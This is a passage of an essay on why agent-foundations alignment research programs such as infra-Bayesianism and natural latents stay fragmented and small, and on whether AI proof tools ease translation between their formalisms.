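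Separate languages can also lead people to prove the same thing twice. In the clearest cases, alignment research overlapped with older academic work. Gilboa and Schmeidler published infra-Bayesianism's update rule in 1993, and Kosoy has pointed out that a 2020 paper by Tian and colleagues on zero-sum games can be read as an infra-Bayesian regret bound. Alignment researchers would have needed to know more economics and game theory to avoid these overlaps, which a common language among their own programs would not have prevented.

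Standardising too early is also a risk. Kosoy said in the discussion of the job advertisement that it was unclear which kind of infradistribution her program needed. Her theory of agents in a physical world seemed to favour one kind, while her early results on learning suggested another that is even narrower than credal sets. She thought a synthesis might be possible, "but at present I don't know." She also said that good learning algorithms seemed more important in practice than a good update rule, although the update rule was a main reason for introducing infradistributions. If other programs had adopted the full formalism at the start, they would have spent effort learning machinery that some of the formalism's later results do not use.

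### Bringing people together

The comparison of natural latents with condensation came out of a research residency run by PIBBSS and Iliad, two organisations that support alignment researchers. The participants had more results than time to write them up. Running a residency takes far fewer resources than designing a universal formalism.

Other events bring more of the programs together. LessWrong lists agent foundations conferences at Carnegie Mellon University in 2025 and 2026, fellowships run by a group called Dovetail, and a 2026 symposium on algorithmic information theory and machine learning. Kosoy has offered mentorships through PIBBSS and MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. These mentorships train people in one toolkit, so more people can read work that uses it, but not necessarily translate between it and others.

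The residency was also an easy case, because both theories use random variables and bits. In a residency on infra-Bayesianism and factored sets, at least half of the participants would first have to learn an unfamiliar subject, and they might then find nothing to translate.

### Do AI systems make switching cheaper?

AI systems that write and check proofs reduce some of these difficulties. Someone who wants to use a theorem from another research program no longer has to follow its proof if Lean has accepted it, and a language model can restate definitions in more familiar notation or work through small examples. People even improved the constant in Lorell's 2026 theorem about natural latents within weeks, although no one had a readable proof.

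But a user must still understand the definitions well enough to know what the theorem means. People find this the hardest part of learning a new toolkit, as the example of the reader who gave up on inframeasures shows. AI could help by explaining definitions to anyone who asks, but it can also give a fluent explanation that is wrong, and a newcomer would have trouble noticing the error.

The same tools make formalisms easier to invent. A researcher with a new definition of agency can now get lemmas, examples and a formal library without persuading a colleague to learn it. Having to persuade someone used to be a useful test of whether a definition was worth having. The LessWrong index contains dozens of posts from 2025 and 2026 with one point and no comments, many of them announcing a new framework, architecture or "algebra" for alignment. The index doesn't record how many were written with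 AI help, but the posts show that proposing a framework is much easier than finding someone to read it.

AI will probably do more to make results easier to prove than to make researchers' attention less scarce. This should encourage translation between established programs, where people already care about both sides, but it should also encourage new programs, because each will need fewer people to keep it going. Which effect is larger may depend on whether researchers ask AI systems to connect their results to existing work before building something new.

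### Other reasons for slow uptake

Unfamiliar mathematics may not be the main obstacle to growth, because some programs that use familiar mathematics have also stayed small. Natural latents need only Shannon entropy, which most machine-learning researchers already know, yet very few people work on them full time. Causal incentive research is better evidence that familiar mathematics helps. It uses Pearl's graphs, has appeared at large conferences, and has prompted follow-up theorems from other researchers. But it also had a base at DeepMind and used examples from ordinary machine learning, such as recommender systems, so its notation may not be why it attracted more work.

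Kosoy and her co-authors have already presented some of their work in terms that learning theorists can follow without knowing what an infradistribution is. Her post "Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits" announced a paper called *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, and "Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory" on the forum became *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* in the conference proceedings. If learning theorists still don't take up the work, it is more likely because they have other problems to solve than because of the terminology.

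Some gaps between formalisms remain even for people who know both. In the discussion of the infra-Bayesian job, someone who knew both theories noted that logical induction had no counterpart to infra-Bayesianism's guarantees for imprecise hypotheses. They thought one might be possible, but saw "onerous obstacles in the way". Those obstacles are mathematical, so a shared notation would make them easier to describe but wouldn't remove them.

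Critics who have learned a toolkit may still reject what it implies. David Matolcsi wrote both the non-technical explanation of infra-Bayesianism and "A mostly critical review" of it. He objected in particular to the monotonicity principle in Kosoy's physicalist theory, under which an agent cannot prefer that a computation not run, and so cannot directly express a wish to prevent suffering. Marcus Ogren published a non-monotonic version of the theory two years later. The effort of learning the toolkit had delayed a useful criticism, which clearer notation would not have answered.

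A lack of tests may matter more than the number of formalisms. Researchers disagree about whether agent foundations needs experiments at all. Some compare it to the theory of computation, which Turing worked out before anyone had built a general-purpose computer. Others think agents may be more like complex systems, where theorists can prove some neat results but must discover much of the behaviour by simulation and observation. Without an agreed test, a newcomer has little evidence about which toolkit is worth months of study, and may reasonably learn none of them.

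A shortage of money may be part of the reason outsiders find the work hard to read, along with the unfamiliar mathematics. Explanatory posts, residencies and careful checking all take paid time, and researchers in a program that can barely support its founders will usually spend that time on new theorems. Demski, who had helped set the field's agenda with *Embedded Agency*, announced in August 2024 that he was leaving MIRI and looking for funding.
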